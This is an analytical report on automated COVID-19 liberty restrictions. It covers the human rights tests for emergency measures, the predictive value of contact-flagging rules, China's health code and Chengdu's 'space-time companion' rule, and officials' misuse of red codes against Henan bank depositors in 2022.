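# Algorithmic Restrictions on Liberty in Emergencies: the COVID-19 Cases and the Safeguards They Call For

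## Automated restrictions and the law of emergencies

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments used computer systems to help decide who could travel, go to work, stay out of quarantine or leave prison. The systems drew on phone-location records, test results, regional infection figures or prisoners' files. In most of these cases the result was an automated restriction, a limit on someone's liberty that follows from the output of a rule or model run on data, with little or no human judgement of that person's case. The usual alternative in 2020 was a blanket restriction, which applies to everyone in a place or category, such as a national lockdown or quarantine for all arrivals from one country.

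Few of these systems were artificial intelligence in any interesting sense. Most applied a fixed rule that a clerk could have applied by hand, such as sending an order to anyone whose phone had been within two metres of an infected person's phone for fifteen minutes. Much of the early enthusiasm concerned contact tracing, which means finding people who were near an infected person so that health workers can test or isolate them. McGregor (2022), in *Regulating Digital and AI Technologies*, observes that many articles called tracing apps "AI-enabled" when some of them only let nearby phones exchange Bluetooth signals. Others sent records to a central store, where machine learning (software that finds patterns in data without a hand-written rule) analysed them, sometimes together with data from other agencies and businesses.

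### From data to ending

The cases differ greatly in detail, but each follows the same six steps, as an invented example shows. A woman takes a bus, and two days later a man who rode the same bus tests positive. The data are the two phones' location records and the man's test result. The rule treats anyone who was within a certain distance of him for a certain time as a contact. The output is the result for her, such as a text message, a red code on her screen or a risk score. Enforcement is what makes her comply with the output, which might be a police visit or a turnstile that stays shut. Correction is what happens if she wants the order withdrawn because she was on the bus behind or had lent her phone to her son. Ending has two parts, since her own order lapses after a set number of days while the system and its records may last for years.

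A fault at one step carries over to the next. Applying even an excellent rule to an incorrect location record will confine the wrong woman, and a right of appeal does not help her if nobody answers the appeals line during her two weeks at home.

Some automated restrictions apply to individuals and others to places. China's colour codes sorted individual phone users into green, yellow and red, whereas a regional tier applies to every resident of the region. This difference affects how a person can challenge a restriction. Someone given a red code can try to show that she was elsewhere. A healthy shopkeeper in a region that has just turned red has no such argument, because the order did not depend on anything specific to him. He can only dispute the region's figures or the thresholds, which is more often a job for a mayor or a lawyer. A regional restriction is therefore a hybrid, triggered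 automatically but applied to everyone in the region.

It also matters whether the output is an order or advice. The same alert asking someone to stay at home for ten days may be backed by a fine in one country and carry no penalty in another. Advice is mostly harmless, but an employer who sends home every worker with an alert turns it into a restriction. Those workers may have nobody to appeal to, since formally no official has decided anything.

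### Why governments turned to them in 2020

The first argument for automation was speed. Early in 2020 there was no vaccine or established treatment, which left distancing, quarantine and contact tracing. Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, asked whether isolating patients and tracing their contacts could stop the epidemic. People with mild symptoms, or none yet, were hard to trace, so tracing that began only after a patient fell ill started late.

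Tracing contacts by hand also took a lot of work. According to *Predicting Public Uptake of Digital Contact Tracing During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a survey study from Singapore, a human tracer would typically find 36 contacts for each patient and spend about 12 hours doing it, and patients forgot people they had met. *Quality and Adoption of COVID-19 Tracing Apps and Recommendations for Development*, a review of European apps, cites modelling that assumed the epidemic would double every 3 to 3.5 days if nobody intervened. At those rates, a thousand new cases a day would require 12,000 hours of tracing, or 1,500 people working eight-hour shifts, and a week later at least 6,000 people would be needed.

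An app avoids this staffing problem but does little when few people use it. In *Effect of manual and digital contact tracing on COVID-19 outbreaks*, Barrat, Cattuto and colleagues (2021) modelled the epidemic using detailed records of real contacts between people. In their model, the benefit of manual tracing rose in proportion to the share of contacts that patients recalled, while the benefit of an app rose with the square of the share of people using it. An app registers a meeting only if both people run it, so it can register 36% of meetings at 60% uptake but only 9% at 30%. The small benefit of a voluntary app with low uptake is one reason for a government to make a system compulsory, or to use records that phones leave behind anyway, as Israel did with phone tracking.

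McGregor describes app tracing as qualitatively different from digitising the work of human tracers. A human tracer can ask by phone whether a wall separated two people, which a Bluetooth signal or location record may not show.

Advocates also presented the apps as a way to avoid or leave a lockdown. Barrat and colleagues similarly argue that targeted measures in general can reduce the social harm of lockdowns by containing the virus where and when it appears. Most of the argument for automated restrictions depends on this comparison with lockdowns, which holds only where the automated restriction replaces a blanket one. Where a government ran both at once, the automated system added to the burden on people already under restriction, and the government needed some other justification for it.

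### The legal tests

International human rights law gives states two ways to restrict a right. The first is limitation, which human rights treaties allow at any time. For example, a state may limit freedom of movement to protect public health if the measure passes certain tests. The second is derogation, by which a state formally suspends some of its treaty obligations during an emergency. Many states have a counterpart in their own law, the emergency power, which a government may use only in a declared or defined crisis and usually with fewer checks than normal.

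Under Article 4 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main United Nations treaty on civil liberties, a state may derogate only in a public emergency that "threatens the life of the nation", and only after officially proclaiming it. The measures may go no further than the situation strictly requires, must fit the state's other international obligations, and may not discriminate solely on grounds such as race or sex. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), Article 15 grew out of a draft of Article 4, and its conditions are nearly identical. Article 15 sets no time limit, and the Court has never explicitly required an emergency to be temporary; it accepted the one in Northern Ireland over many years. The Court also leaves governments a wide margin in judging whether an emergency exists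 and what it calls for.

The fullest account of what these clauses require is the United Nations' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), which came from a meeting of 31 experts at Siracusa, Italy, in the spring of 1984. The AAICJ's edition of the *Siracusa Principles* describes the meeting as the first of its kind. The text is guidance and is not binding by itself, but lawyers applied it constantly during the pandemic, and it fits automated systems better than its date would suggest. A restriction needs a basis in law, and the legal rules must be "clear and accessible to everyone", which is hard to reconcile with a secret threshold. The restriction must answer a pressing need, pursue a legitimate aim, be proportionate to that aim, and be no more restrictive than the aim requires. The state bears the burden of proof. Lawyers usually use "proportionality"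 to cover whether a restriction serves a legitimate aim, is needed for it, and limits liberty no more than the aim justifies. People must be able to challenge abusive application and obtain a remedy.

The Principles limit the length of a derogation more strictly than the European case law does. A state must end its derogation as soon as the emergency allows, and the legislature must review the need for it promptly and periodically. Once the derogation ends, the state must correct injustices and compensate the people who suffered them. The judgement of the national authorities "cannot be accepted as conclusive".

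Few governments formally derogated from human rights treaties in 2020. Adamowski (2026), in *Pandemic-Related Cases before the European Court of Human Rights*, lists ten European states that did, among them Romania, Latvia and Serbia. *COVID-19, Counter-Terrorism and Emergency Law*, Ní Aoláin's report as UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, finds that states around the world generally did not notify treaty bodies. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Statement on derogations from the Covenant in connection with the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020) criticised states that took emergency measures seriously affecting their obligations without notifying anyone, but it also told states not to derogate where ordinary limitations would suffice. A missing notification could therefore reflect either a failure to report or a proper decision not to derogate. In either case, a state that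 had not derogated had to justify its restrictions under the ordinary tests, with no allowance for the emergency beyond what those tests already permit.

European law distinguishes a restriction on movement from a deprivation of liberty, and a person whom the state has deprived of liberty has a right to a speedy court decision on whether that is lawful. The European Court of Human Rights' *The notion of deprivation of liberty* (2025) describes the difference as one of degree, which depends on the type, duration, effects and manner of the measure. Even six days of house arrest counts as deprivation, but Romania's 52-day general lockdown did not. Leblanc, in *Lockdown does not constitute deprivation of liberty*, reports two of the Court's reasons: the lockdown was "not individual in nature", and the applicant could leave home for certain purposes. Neither reason applies to an automated quarantine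 order that names one person and forbids her to go out at all. Such an order is closer to house arrest than the lockdown was, though it may be far shorter, and this is partly because it targets one person, which was promoted as a way to spare everybody else.

The Court rarely assessed whether pandemic rules were justified. Adamowski shows that it rejected many applications because the applicants had not shown how the rules affected them personally or had not first gone to their national courts. People therefore had to rely mostly on quick, local remedies, where these existed. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to learn of a decision, see its grounds, challenge it before someone who can change it, and get a result in time to matter. A person whose appeal succeeds the day after a fourteen-day quarantine ends has had some remedy but not contestability, because the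 result came too late to shorten the quarantine.

A sunset clause ends a power, a system or a right to hold data on a set date unless somebody renews it. Scholars have studied how often renewal becomes routine. Grogan (2022), in *COVID-19, The Rule of Law and Democracy*, justifies such clauses on the grounds that emergencies reward fast law-making over scrutiny and that exceptional powers become more normal the longer they last. Purpose limitation is a legal rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another. It guards against mission creep, the use of a system or its data for purposes other than the one that justified it. Mission creep can also bring existing powers into an emergency response. Ní Aoláin documents governments using counter-terrorism laws and agencies for pandemic work.

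### What share of the flagged are infected

Whether an automated restriction is proportionate depends partly on the system's positive predictive value, which is the share of the people it flags who really have the condition it looks for. Suppose that in a hypothetical town of 100,000 people, a rule flags 80% of those who carry the virus and 5% of those who do not. The rule's positive predictive value depends heavily on how common the virus is.

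| | 0.5% of the town infected | 10% of the town infected |
|---|---|---|
| Infected people | 500 | 10,000 |
| Infected people flagged | 400 | 8,000 |
| Uninfected people flagged | 4,975 | 4,500 |
| Positive predictive value | 7.4% | 64% |

In the first column about 93 of every 100 people under quarantine are free of the virus. The rule is the same in both columns. At low prevalence there are so many uninfected people that 5% of them swamp the few real cases. In general, if $p$ is the share of people infected, $s$ the share of infected people whom the rule flags and $f$ the share of uninfected people whom it flags, then

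$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}.$$

A government can raise the figure by narrowing the rule, but it will miss more cases. *Digital proximity tracing on empirical contact networks for pandemic control*, another modelling study that used real contact data, found that stricter policies contained the epidemic better but caused "unnecessary large-scale quarantines". The best balance came from counting only contacts longer than 15 to 20 minutes and closer than 2 to 3 metres. Adding contacts of contacts did not help.

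A rule with a low predictive value may still be justified, depending on the alternatives. A lockdown of the same town would confine all 100,000 people to catch 500, a predictive value of half a per cent, and the rule's is about fifteen times higher. But the rule looks crude compared with a scheme that tests each flagged person and releases those who are clear. Since the Siracusa Principles allow no more restriction than the aim requires, a state with enough reliable tests has to justify the rule against testing as well as against lockdown.

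### Two meanings of "wrongly quarantined"

Someone who is quarantined for two weeks and never falls ill may feel that there has been a mistake. The system may have wrongly placed her near an infected person because of a bad location record, a borrowed phone or a wrong name. Or she may have been near an infected person and not caught the virus, in which case the rule worked as intended and her quarantine was a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary.

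Suppose 1,000 of the 4,975 uninfected people in the first column had never been near a case. An official could then correctly report that 19% of the orders were wrong, counting only those 1,000, while a critic could correctly report 93%, counting everyone who was uninfected.

A court can easily recognise the first kind of error, whether or not a computer was involved. The European Court of Human Rights' *COVID-19 health crisis* (2024) summarises *Feilazoo v. Malta*, in which the authorities moved a man in immigration detention from nearly seven weeks of isolation into quarters where new arrivals were in quarantine. Nothing indicated that he needed quarantine, and the move put him among people who might infect him. The Court found that his conditions of detention breached the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment.

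A bus ticket or a work rota may be enough to overturn an order of this first kind, but no document helps the woman who really was on the bus. Only a test, a shorter quarantine or a narrower rule would have spared her, and an official hearing her appeal usually cannot change the policy on any of these. The number of successful appeals therefore mainly measures the first kind of error, and only among people who managed to appeal.

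## China's health code

On 9 February 2020, seventeen days after the lockdown of Wuhan, the payment company Alipay launched a "health code" for Hangzhou, its home city. On the same day Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, launched another with the government of Shenzhen. *The Value of Big Data in a Pandemic* (Xiao 2021) collected launch dates for 322 Chinese cities and found that all had a code by the end of March. *COVID-19 and Health Code* (Liang 2020) reports that the codes reached more than 300 cities and at least 900 million users. In November 2022 people in China still needed a clear code to enter most public places.

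Chinese cities and provinces had their own health codes, mostly as small programs inside WeChat and Alipay, and the national government added another without replacing them. A provincial data centre developed Sichuan's platform and a state-owned company developed Guizhou's (Zhong 2022, *China's COVID Apps*). Early on, cities did not recognise each other's codes, and Xiao notes that different codes sometimes gave the same person different results. The government urged mutual recognition by the end of 2020, but in January 2022 Teng (2022) found that people travelling between provinces often still had to download several apps and show a green code on each.

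### Data, colours and thresholds

China's standards body issued a national standard for the codes on 29 April 2020. Liu (2021), in *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*, summarises the four kinds of data it called for:

- personal details, such as name, identity number and phone number
- the person's health that day, including temperature, symptoms and contact with high-risk people
- places visited
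- health records, such as test results

Users supplied much of this information in a questionnaire about the previous two weeks. The rest could come from many sources, including lists of close contacts, temperature readings from checkpoints, and data about phones that had stayed too long in an at-risk area, according to a review of the standard by TechNode, a technology news site.

The standard dealt mainly with making databases compatible. It left each region to set its own risk levels and handle complaints about them.

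The health code assigned each person a colour. Green let a person move freely. In early 2020, Xiao writes, yellow meant 7 days of quarantine and red meant 14, after which the code turned green again. Some descriptions define red as "infected", but local governments used it more loosely. Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen report in *Red, Yellow, Green* that when one resident of a Shenzhen building tested positive in October 2022, everyone else in the building got a red code, and so did the classmates of the resident's two children.

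In Shenzhen, a person's code turned yellow if they went too long without a test, regardless of their exposure to the virus. Zhao's aunt, who could not go out for testing in the weeks after lung surgery, got a yellow code and then a call from the local government warning that it would turn red. She accepted the red code on the understanding that nobody would come to her door. The code worked as a penalty for missing tests, and a government that wanted more testing could tighten the rule without new evidence about who was infected.

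As far as the published descriptions show, none of this required artificial intelligence, though people often assumed that it did. One of Liu's interviewees was a retired teacher whose neighbours wanted him in quarantine because of his out-of-town number plate. He protested that artificial intelligence and big data had scientifically calculated his green code, but the officials were unmoved.

### Inspectors at the doors

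The code restricted people only because inspectors checked visitors' screens at the entrances to offices, shops and housing compounds. They let in people with green codes, and stopped the others and reported them to the disease control department. In some places visitors first scanned a QR code posted at the door, which also recorded their visit.

Enforcing the health code took a great deal of labour. One of Liu's interviewees, a community worker, had to put up iron fences around an old housing estate because people could walk in from anywhere, which made a checkpoint useless. Residents broke the fences or jumped over them. The police came along but never really arrested anyone, though she found that "the uniform helps".

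The code was formally voluntary, but Teng reports that it was effectively impossible to move around China without one. State media described a man, reportedly on the run for decades, who gave himself up because he could no longer enter shops or find work. Under this pressure, people signed up quickly. In Zhejiang, the province around Hangzhou, about 90% of the population had a code within 15 days. According to Xiao, 98.2% of the province's codes were green on 24 February 2020 and 1.8% were yellow or red.

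### Beijing's pop-up windows

In Beijing's version, when the app connected someone with a possible risk, a pop-up window replaced the green code until the person cleared it, usually by taking a test. Zhang, in *China's Covid-19 health code*, describes a man who got one at the gate of a park where he had gone for a run. The message said that he might have crossed paths with someone at risk or travelled through a risky area, and that he could be legally responsible if an outbreak spread because of him. He signed forms about his movements, took a test and got his green code back without learning why the pop-up had appeared.

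The triggers went well beyond contact with a case. In January 2022, shortly before the Winter Olympics, the city quietly began showing the pop-up window to anyone who had bought medicine for a possible COVID symptom, such as a cough or a dry throat. Thousands of people found out at the doors of offices and shopping malls. South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* lists four reasons the city gave later that year for a pop-up: a visit in the past seven days to a city with cases, a visit to a place where someone exposed to the virus had been, a recent trip abroad, or no test in the past 72 hours. Many people who got the pop-up reported that none of these applied to them.

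A pop-up on Beijing's health code blocked the purchase of train and plane tickets, so residents on business trips could not go home. A 29-year-old woman missed a professional exam and feared for her job. A woman with an autoimmune disease could not reach the Beijing hospital where she had an urgent appointment. Beijing never imposed a hard lockdown in this period, and the pop-ups helped it avoid one, but much of the burden fell on people who happened to be away.

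The city admitted errors more than once. Ge's *Beijing residents barred from entering capital due to 'data error'* reports that it apologised in November 2021 after hundreds of residents who met every requirement could not get back. Caixin's *Beijing's 'Space-Time Overlap' Criteria for Fighting Covid* (2021) records a promise at that time to look into complaints and restore ticket purchases for people without "abnormal conditions". A year later the same complaints had returned. Du's *Beijing authorities respond to health code concerns* (2022) reports that on 7 November 2022 a city spokesman told people to call the 12345 hotline, where their requests would be "replied to and solved in time". The woman who missed her exam had called repeatedly but never learned why she had the pop-up or when it would go away. On 12 November the city promised to clear those affected.

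Zhou Zijun, a public health expert at Peking University who defended the pop-ups, said they were so broad because officials would rather flag too many people than take the blame for an outbreak. Liu describes the same pressure on senior officials, who were personally answerable for outbreaks in their areas. Officials who set thresholds therefore had a strong reason to avoid missing cases and little reason to worry about flagging uninfected people.

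### Chengdu's "space-time companions"

Chengdu, a south-western city of over 20 million people, is the clearest example of such a threshold because its rule was public and doctors there later published the results. On 3 November 2021 a patient with a fever tested positive. *Epidemic history investigation*, by Li, Li and colleagues, describes what the authorities did next.

The government asked the phone companies for data from base stations, satellites and Wi-Fi networks. A program then searched for "space-time companions", meaning anyone who had stayed in the same 800-by-800-metre grid square as the infected person for more than 10 minutes in the last 14 days. Each companion's health code turned from green to yellow. Officials looked up the companions' phone numbers in the police system and sent text messages telling them to go home at once. They telephoned those who did not confirm, and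 then their families. Medical staff tested people at home twice in three days, while community workers helped with shopping. Two negative results turned the code green again. Anyone who tested positive went to hospital, and a new search began for that patient's companions.

Press reports add a condition that Li and colleagues do not mention. Caixin's *More Chinese Cities Adopt Broader 'Space-Time' Criteria* (2021), citing the state broadcaster CCTV, and Ma's *Police in China's Chengdu city use big data to trace potential contacts* both report that either the patient or the companion must have spent more than 30 hours in the city during the 14 days. In that form the condition excluded almost nobody, since any patient who lived in Chengdu satisfied it for everyone nearby. South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus in China* gives a different version, in which spending 30 hours in a high-risk zone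 was a separate reason for being flagged, which would have made the rule broader.

The square covered 640,000 square metres, about as much as 90 football pitches, not the "800 square metres" given in the same article. That is more than 20,000 times the area within three metres of a person, the upper end of the range that worked best in the modelling of tracing apps described earlier. A person on the twentieth floor of a tower could be counted as the companion of someone who had sat in a café half a kilometre away.

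Other cities used different definitions. Changsha's disease control centre, for instance, counted phones that had connected to the same base station as a patient's phone for a certain period. An official at the national disease control centre told Caixin that the definitions still needed to be unified.

### The rule's results

The first search produced 82,000 companions within four hours. South China Morning Post attributes them to five confirmed cases, which comes to about 16,400 people for each. A second round added nearly 200,000. In their abstract, Li and colleagues give totals of more than 450,000 companions and 27 infected people among them, so the rule's positive predictive value was

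$$\frac{27}{450{,}000} = 0.00006,$$

or about 1 in 16,700.

The paper is inconsistent about these figures. The abstract reports four rounds of screening and 27 infections, but the body reports three rounds and 26 infections, with 14 found by 7 November, 12 more by 11 November and none in the third round. The paper also doesn't explain how the two large rounds, which total about 282,000 people, became 450,000. A difference of one infection hardly changes the result. Even if all of the first 14 cases came from the first 82,000 companions, that round's predictive value was only about 1 in 5,900.

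The rule flagged about 2.25% of Chengdu, less than half the 5% of uninfected people flagged in the previous section's hypothetical town. Its predictive value was still very low because almost nobody in the city had the virus. If the 27 were the only infected people in a city of 20 million, a resident picked at random had a 1 in 740,000 chance of being infected. A flagged resident was about 44 times as likely to be infected, but more than 99.99% of those flagged were uninfected.

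The burden can be measured in person-days, where one person-day is one person at home for one day. The total for companions, assuming each stayed home for the three days of testing, can be compared with the total for a lockdown that, with citywide testing, would have found the same 27 people.

| | People at home | Days each | Person-days | Person-days per infected person found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
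| Chengdu's rule | 450,000 | 3 | 1.35 million | 50,000 |
| Citywide lockdown, 3 days | 20 million | 3 | 60 million | 2.2 million |
| Citywide lockdown, 14 days | 20 million | 14 | 280 million | 10.4 million |

The rule required fifty thousand person-days at home, or about 137 years, for each infection found. A three-day lockdown would have required 44 times as much time at home, and a two-week lockdown about 207 times as much. If lockdown was the real alternative, the rule was far less restrictive.

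It is not clear that the rule was needed to find all 27 people, because it ran alongside mass testing and ordinary contact tracing. Li and colleagues describe later rounds of testing for everybody in the city, and the South China Morning Post describes people queuing for tests at six in the morning in a housing complex with no reported case. Close contacts were quarantined separately, including 30 colleagues of one teacher and 90 pupils, each with a parent. Some of the 27 may have been relatives or colleagues of patients whom human tracers would have found anyway, and the paper does not count them separately.

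The study also has no control group, so it cannot show whether the outbreak, which ended on 24 November, would have ended without the rule. Li and colleagues accept that Chengdu alone cannot prove the method effective. They recommend it as a supplement to ordinary tracing, early in an outbreak and where phone coverage is good.

Experts disagreed about the method at the time. Jin Dongyan, a virologist at the University of Hong Kong quoted in China Daily's *What are 'space-time contacts'?* (2021), thought it less than ideal but possibly better than testing a whole city. Jin was right about the number of swabs, since testing 450,000 people twice takes 900,000 and testing the whole city once takes 20 million. But mass testing does not require people to stay at home for three days. An official of the Henan disease control centre told the same newspaper that companions faced only "slightly lower"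 risk than close contacts, which is very hard to reconcile with the figure of 1 in 16,700.

Three public health experts in Chengdu, Li Jiayuan, Wang Chuan and Chen Fujun, published an open letter against the rule. They pointed out that companions did not fit any national category of contact, since the national guideline defined a close contact as someone who had shared an enclosed space with a patient. They argued that the yellow codes wasted tests, caused panic and disrupted lives, and they asked for privacy protection.

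Nearly all of the 450,000 people had been in the square, so they had no error to appeal. Ma reports that they had to take the tests even without any direct contact. Testing limited the harm because it ended their restrictions after about three days, probably faster than most appeals would have.

### Wrong codes and unexplained codes

Appeals matter more when the record is wrong. In October 2022 a visitor to Changsha, whom Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen call Jing, received a message that she had been in the same place at the same time as someone with COVID-19. The place was a quarantine hotel, which a tourist could not have entered. Tao, who had travelled with her, received no message. Jing filed a complaint through an app and waited 50 minutes on a helpline before being told that the system was down for maintenance. The district disease control centre sent her to the community centre, where a worker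 refused to forward the complaint unless she had a ticket to leave the city that day. The worker conceded that the code might be a mistake, but said "we don't know why and we can't undo it". The next morning the same worker forwarded the complaint, and the code turned green within seconds.

The worker explained that many departments could assign a yellow code but that the community centre could not remove one. The power to assign codes was spread so widely that officials in Henan were able to turn codes red in June 2022 to keep protesters at home, as the next section describes.

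Liu's study gives the best picture of everyday use. With two research assistants, Liu interviewed 38 people in 15 provinces between 30 April and 30 June 2020. The sample was young, with an average age of 29, and came from personal contacts and social media. All the interviewees could use the app, and all but one had only ever had a green code before the interview, so the study probably understates how often people had problems with the code.

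The exception was a student in Tianjin whose code turned red in March 2020 for no reason he could see. When the inspector refused to let him into his own housing compound, he jumped the wall. He called the contact number, but the representative could not tell him what was wrong and could only file an appeal for other staff to check. He spent the evening afraid that his neighbours would see police or doctors at his door. The code turned green again at two in the morning. The appeal had taken only hours, but nobody ever told him the grounds for the decision.

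The system also gave green codes to some people who should have had red ones. During the Chengdu outbreak, the South China Morning Post interviewed a woman who was in quarantine as a close contact but still had a green code.

Sometimes the health code failed for a whole city or province. Hangzhou's code went down in the morning rush hour on 20 February 2020, and the codes of Hebei province and the city of Kunming were out for hours about a month later. Some inspectors switched to paper forms, while others turned everyone away. Teng reports that in Xi'an a sudden order to test millions of people crashed the system in December 2021, and that it crashed again in January, when the city was already in lockdown.

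Local officials also overrode the code, mostly to be stricter. They confined people with yellow codes but did not always release people with green ones. A journalist from Hubei, the province where the pandemic began, got a green code after a month's quarantine. Local staff then messaged him that "big data" had produced the code and that local policy would determine whether he could go out. They kept him in for two more weeks. After he moved to Guangzhou, people still refused him entry to events when they learned where he was from.

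Users found ways around the health code. Many showed an old screenshot of a green code to save time, so cities added a running clock to the display, and somebody then built a fake app with a moving clock. Others gave false answers. A law student with a chronic sore throat reported no symptoms because she doubted that the system could tell her condition from COVID. False answers like hers made the data less reliable, and one bus driver stopped checking codes because, he said, "People made the information up."

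Enforcement was uneven. A film director who had visited more than ten cities thought the code useless in 95% of the places he went. Supermarkets did not want to slow their customers down. One inspector in Shanghai waved through anyone who spoke the local dialect, so the burden of the code depended partly on whether a person seemed local.

### People without phones

According to figures Liu cites, 897 million of China's 1.4 billion people had internet-capable phones in 2019. About 500 million did not, many of them children or old people. One interviewee's grandfather stayed at home for months because the app confused him, and his family brought him groceries.

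Poverty could have the same effect. A young man who had lost his job in the Netherlands returned to Guangzhou and had to pay for his own quarantine. By the end he had little money and a broken phone. Without a code he could not go anywhere, and he could not afford to stay at the hotel. He walked more than 20 kilometres to the city centre with a small map.

There were some alternatives to showing the code on one's own phone. Xiao notes that people could print their code and have an inspector's device display the colour. *Innovative public strategies in response to COVID‐19*, a review of Chinese practice, describes features that let one person hold codes for relatives. Some community offices issued paper certificates to elderly residents, but these were not accepted everywhere. One woman's grandmother used hers to leave her housing compound but could not board the subway, where staff accepted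 only the app. Yu (2022), in *Living in the era of codes*, argues that the system made discrimination against the elderly and other people left behind by digital technology seem normal, but also traces how officials and designers adapted it to these groups' needs.

People without a health code were kept out of most public places because they lacked the proof of being safe that others carried. They had not been classified as a risk, so they had no yellow or red code to contest.

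### Did the codes reduce the spread?

Xiao's study is the most serious attempt to measure the code's effect. Cities launched their codes at different times between 9 February and 31 March 2020, so Xiao could compare cities that already had one with those that did not yet. About two weeks after launch, the growth of infections was around 70% lower than in the comparison cities. After four weeks, nitrogen dioxide emissions, which Xiao uses as a measure of economic activity, were 24% higher. Cities with a code also had about half as many local cases for each infected traveller likely to have arrived. Using a model fitted to these results, Xiao estimates that the code detected 53% of infections and saved around 200,000 lives.

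Xiao tested whether the results could be explained by cities launching codes when their outbreaks were already fading. Xiao found no difference in trends before launch, and the results held after controlling for how much people moved about and each city's emergency level, and after matching cities with similar numbers of cases. Xiao also used the popularity of payment apps in 2018 to predict how early a city would launch, reasoning that their popularity then could not depend on what officials knew about the virus in 2020.

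That last test implies that emissions would be 3.3 times higher in a city that launched a code on the first day than in one that never launched. This is too large to believe, because emissions had fallen by only about 40% after the Wuhan lockdown, and a complete recovery would have raised them by about two thirds. Places where many people used Alipay probably differed in other ways that helped them reopen, such as having more office workers. The main comparison also has a problem, because every city had a code within seven weeks and the group without one kept shrinking. A launch brought checkpoints and returning workers along with the app, and Xiao regards reopening as partly an effect of the code.

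The codes, together with the checkpoints around them, probably did some good in early 2020, when tests were scarce and the practical alternative was keeping everyone at home, but how much is uncertain. The study does not cover the later years, when testing was plentiful and the thresholds had widened.

Simulations cannot fill the gap in evidence about the health code's accuracy. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Precise control balances epidemic mitigation and economic growth*, found that quarantining only people with yellow and red codes would cut deaths in Shanghai by 97% compared with no control, at far less economic cost than shutting the city. But they reduced the code to two numbers, the share of infections detected and the share of people quarantined, so its accuracy is an assumption of the model. *A methodology for evaluating digital contact tracing apps*, another modelling study,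 assumes that China's system caught half of real contacts and wrongly flagged 40% of non-contacts.

Better data exist for Beijing in the spring of 2022. By then every public place had its own QR code at the door, and tracers could list everyone who had entered a place within three hours after a patient did. *Estimating the contribution of setting-specific contacts to SARS-CoV-2 transmission* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,230 cases and 220,878 contacts, all of whom were tested several times. It estimates that someone who had only shared a place and time with a patient had a 0.88% chance of infection, compared with 31% for someone who shared a home with one.

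That rate is still low, but it is nearly 150 times Chengdu's. Beijing kept contacts under observation for 17 days, compared with three in Chengdu, but used only about 1,900 person-days of observation for each infection, against Chengdu's 50,000. Part of the difference must come from the virus, since Beijing faced the more contagious Omicron variant and Chengdu had Delta, and part from Beijing's rate being a model estimate. But a scan at a door also places a person in one building, while Chengdu's grid could only place someone within an area of 64 hectares.

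In the Beijing data, 38% of the traced infections passed between people whose only link was being in the same place at the same time. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the controls, which reduced other kinds of contact. They estimate that without controls, such encounters would account for 11% of transmission, and transmission at home for 40%.

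## The Zhengzhou red codes and the end of the health code

In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, turned the health codes of 1,317 bank customers red, though nobody suspected the customers of carrying the virus. They were trying to get their savings back, and the red codes kept many of them from reaching the city to protest. The case is the best-documented misuse of a health code, mainly because the city's own investigators named the officials responsible.

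### From frozen deposits to red codes

On 18 April 2022 four rural banks in Henan closed their online services, supposedly to upgrade their systems. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reports that the banks then refused withdrawals at the counter too, saying they were cooperating with police over a financial crime linked to a shareholder. Customers travelled to Zhengzhou to press the regulators. Thornton's *Grid Meets Web* dates the first protest, outside the banking regulator's office, to late May.

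By the second week of June, officials had put a list of the banks' customers into the health code system. If someone on the list scanned a QR code in Henan, their health code turned red. Thornton describes customers who arrived by train, scanned the code at the station's south exit and then could not leave the station.

Other customers got red codes without travelling to Zhengzhou. A woman in Qingdao who was planning a trip there scanned one of the city's QR codes on 11 June and got a red Zhengzhou code. A week later her Qingdao code turned red as well, though she had not left Qingdao. On 14 June a customer in Zhengzhou found that her code and those of four relatives in the same household registration were red. The list, or the program that used it, may therefore have covered customers' relatives through the household register. All five codes turned green later that day, after heavy press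 coverage.

The city's discipline inspectors announced an investigation on 17 June and published their findings five days later. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, 446 of the 1,317 customers got a red code after arriving in Henan and scanning a code there. The other 871, about two thirds, were not in the province. The inspectors blamed five people.

| Person | Position | Role | Punishment |
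|---|---|---|---|
| Feng Xianbin | Head of social governance at the city's epidemic control centre; senior official of the Party commission for political and legal affairs | Made the decision | Dismissed from Party and government posts |
| Zhang Linlin | Feng's deputy at the centre; head of the city's Communist Youth League | Made the decision | Serious Party warning and demotion |
| Chen Chong | One of two officials responsible for social stability and health code management | Carried it out | Serious demerit |
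| Zhao Yong | The other of these two officials | Carried it out | Demerit |
| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of the city's big data company | Carried it out | Demerit |

The inspectors called it a typical abuse of power and found that the five had broken Henan's rules on managing health codes and changing their colour. Caixin's *Local Officials Punished for Abusing China's Health Code System* (2022) reports that the aim was to stop people from withdrawing their money from the banks.

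The inspectors did not explain how the officials had obtained the customers' details. Chen Zhi, a Shanghai lawyer, told Sixth Tone that the banks should be liable for breach of contract if they had disclosed the information, but that it was unclear whether the banking regulators were liable too. He pointed out that the announcement dealt only with punishment inside the Party, and that any legal liability would depend on further investigation. The depositors learned from the announcement who had turned their codes red, but it offered them no compensation. Thornton records that one Zhengzhou resident filed a petition against the provincial health authority after officials had changed the resident's code for three days without justification.

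### Red again in July

Three weeks after the punishments, the red codes came back. For *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022), Sixth Tone spoke to nine depositors in different provinces whose codes had turned red on 7 or 8 July although they had not left their cities. One of them, Jia Mei, a homemaker in Shandong, saw the red code at six in the morning. She called Zhengzhou's hotline two hours later, and within minutes the code was green. The staff did not explain the change. A man in Shenzhen claimed that the authorities there had taken him to a quarantine centre because of his red code.

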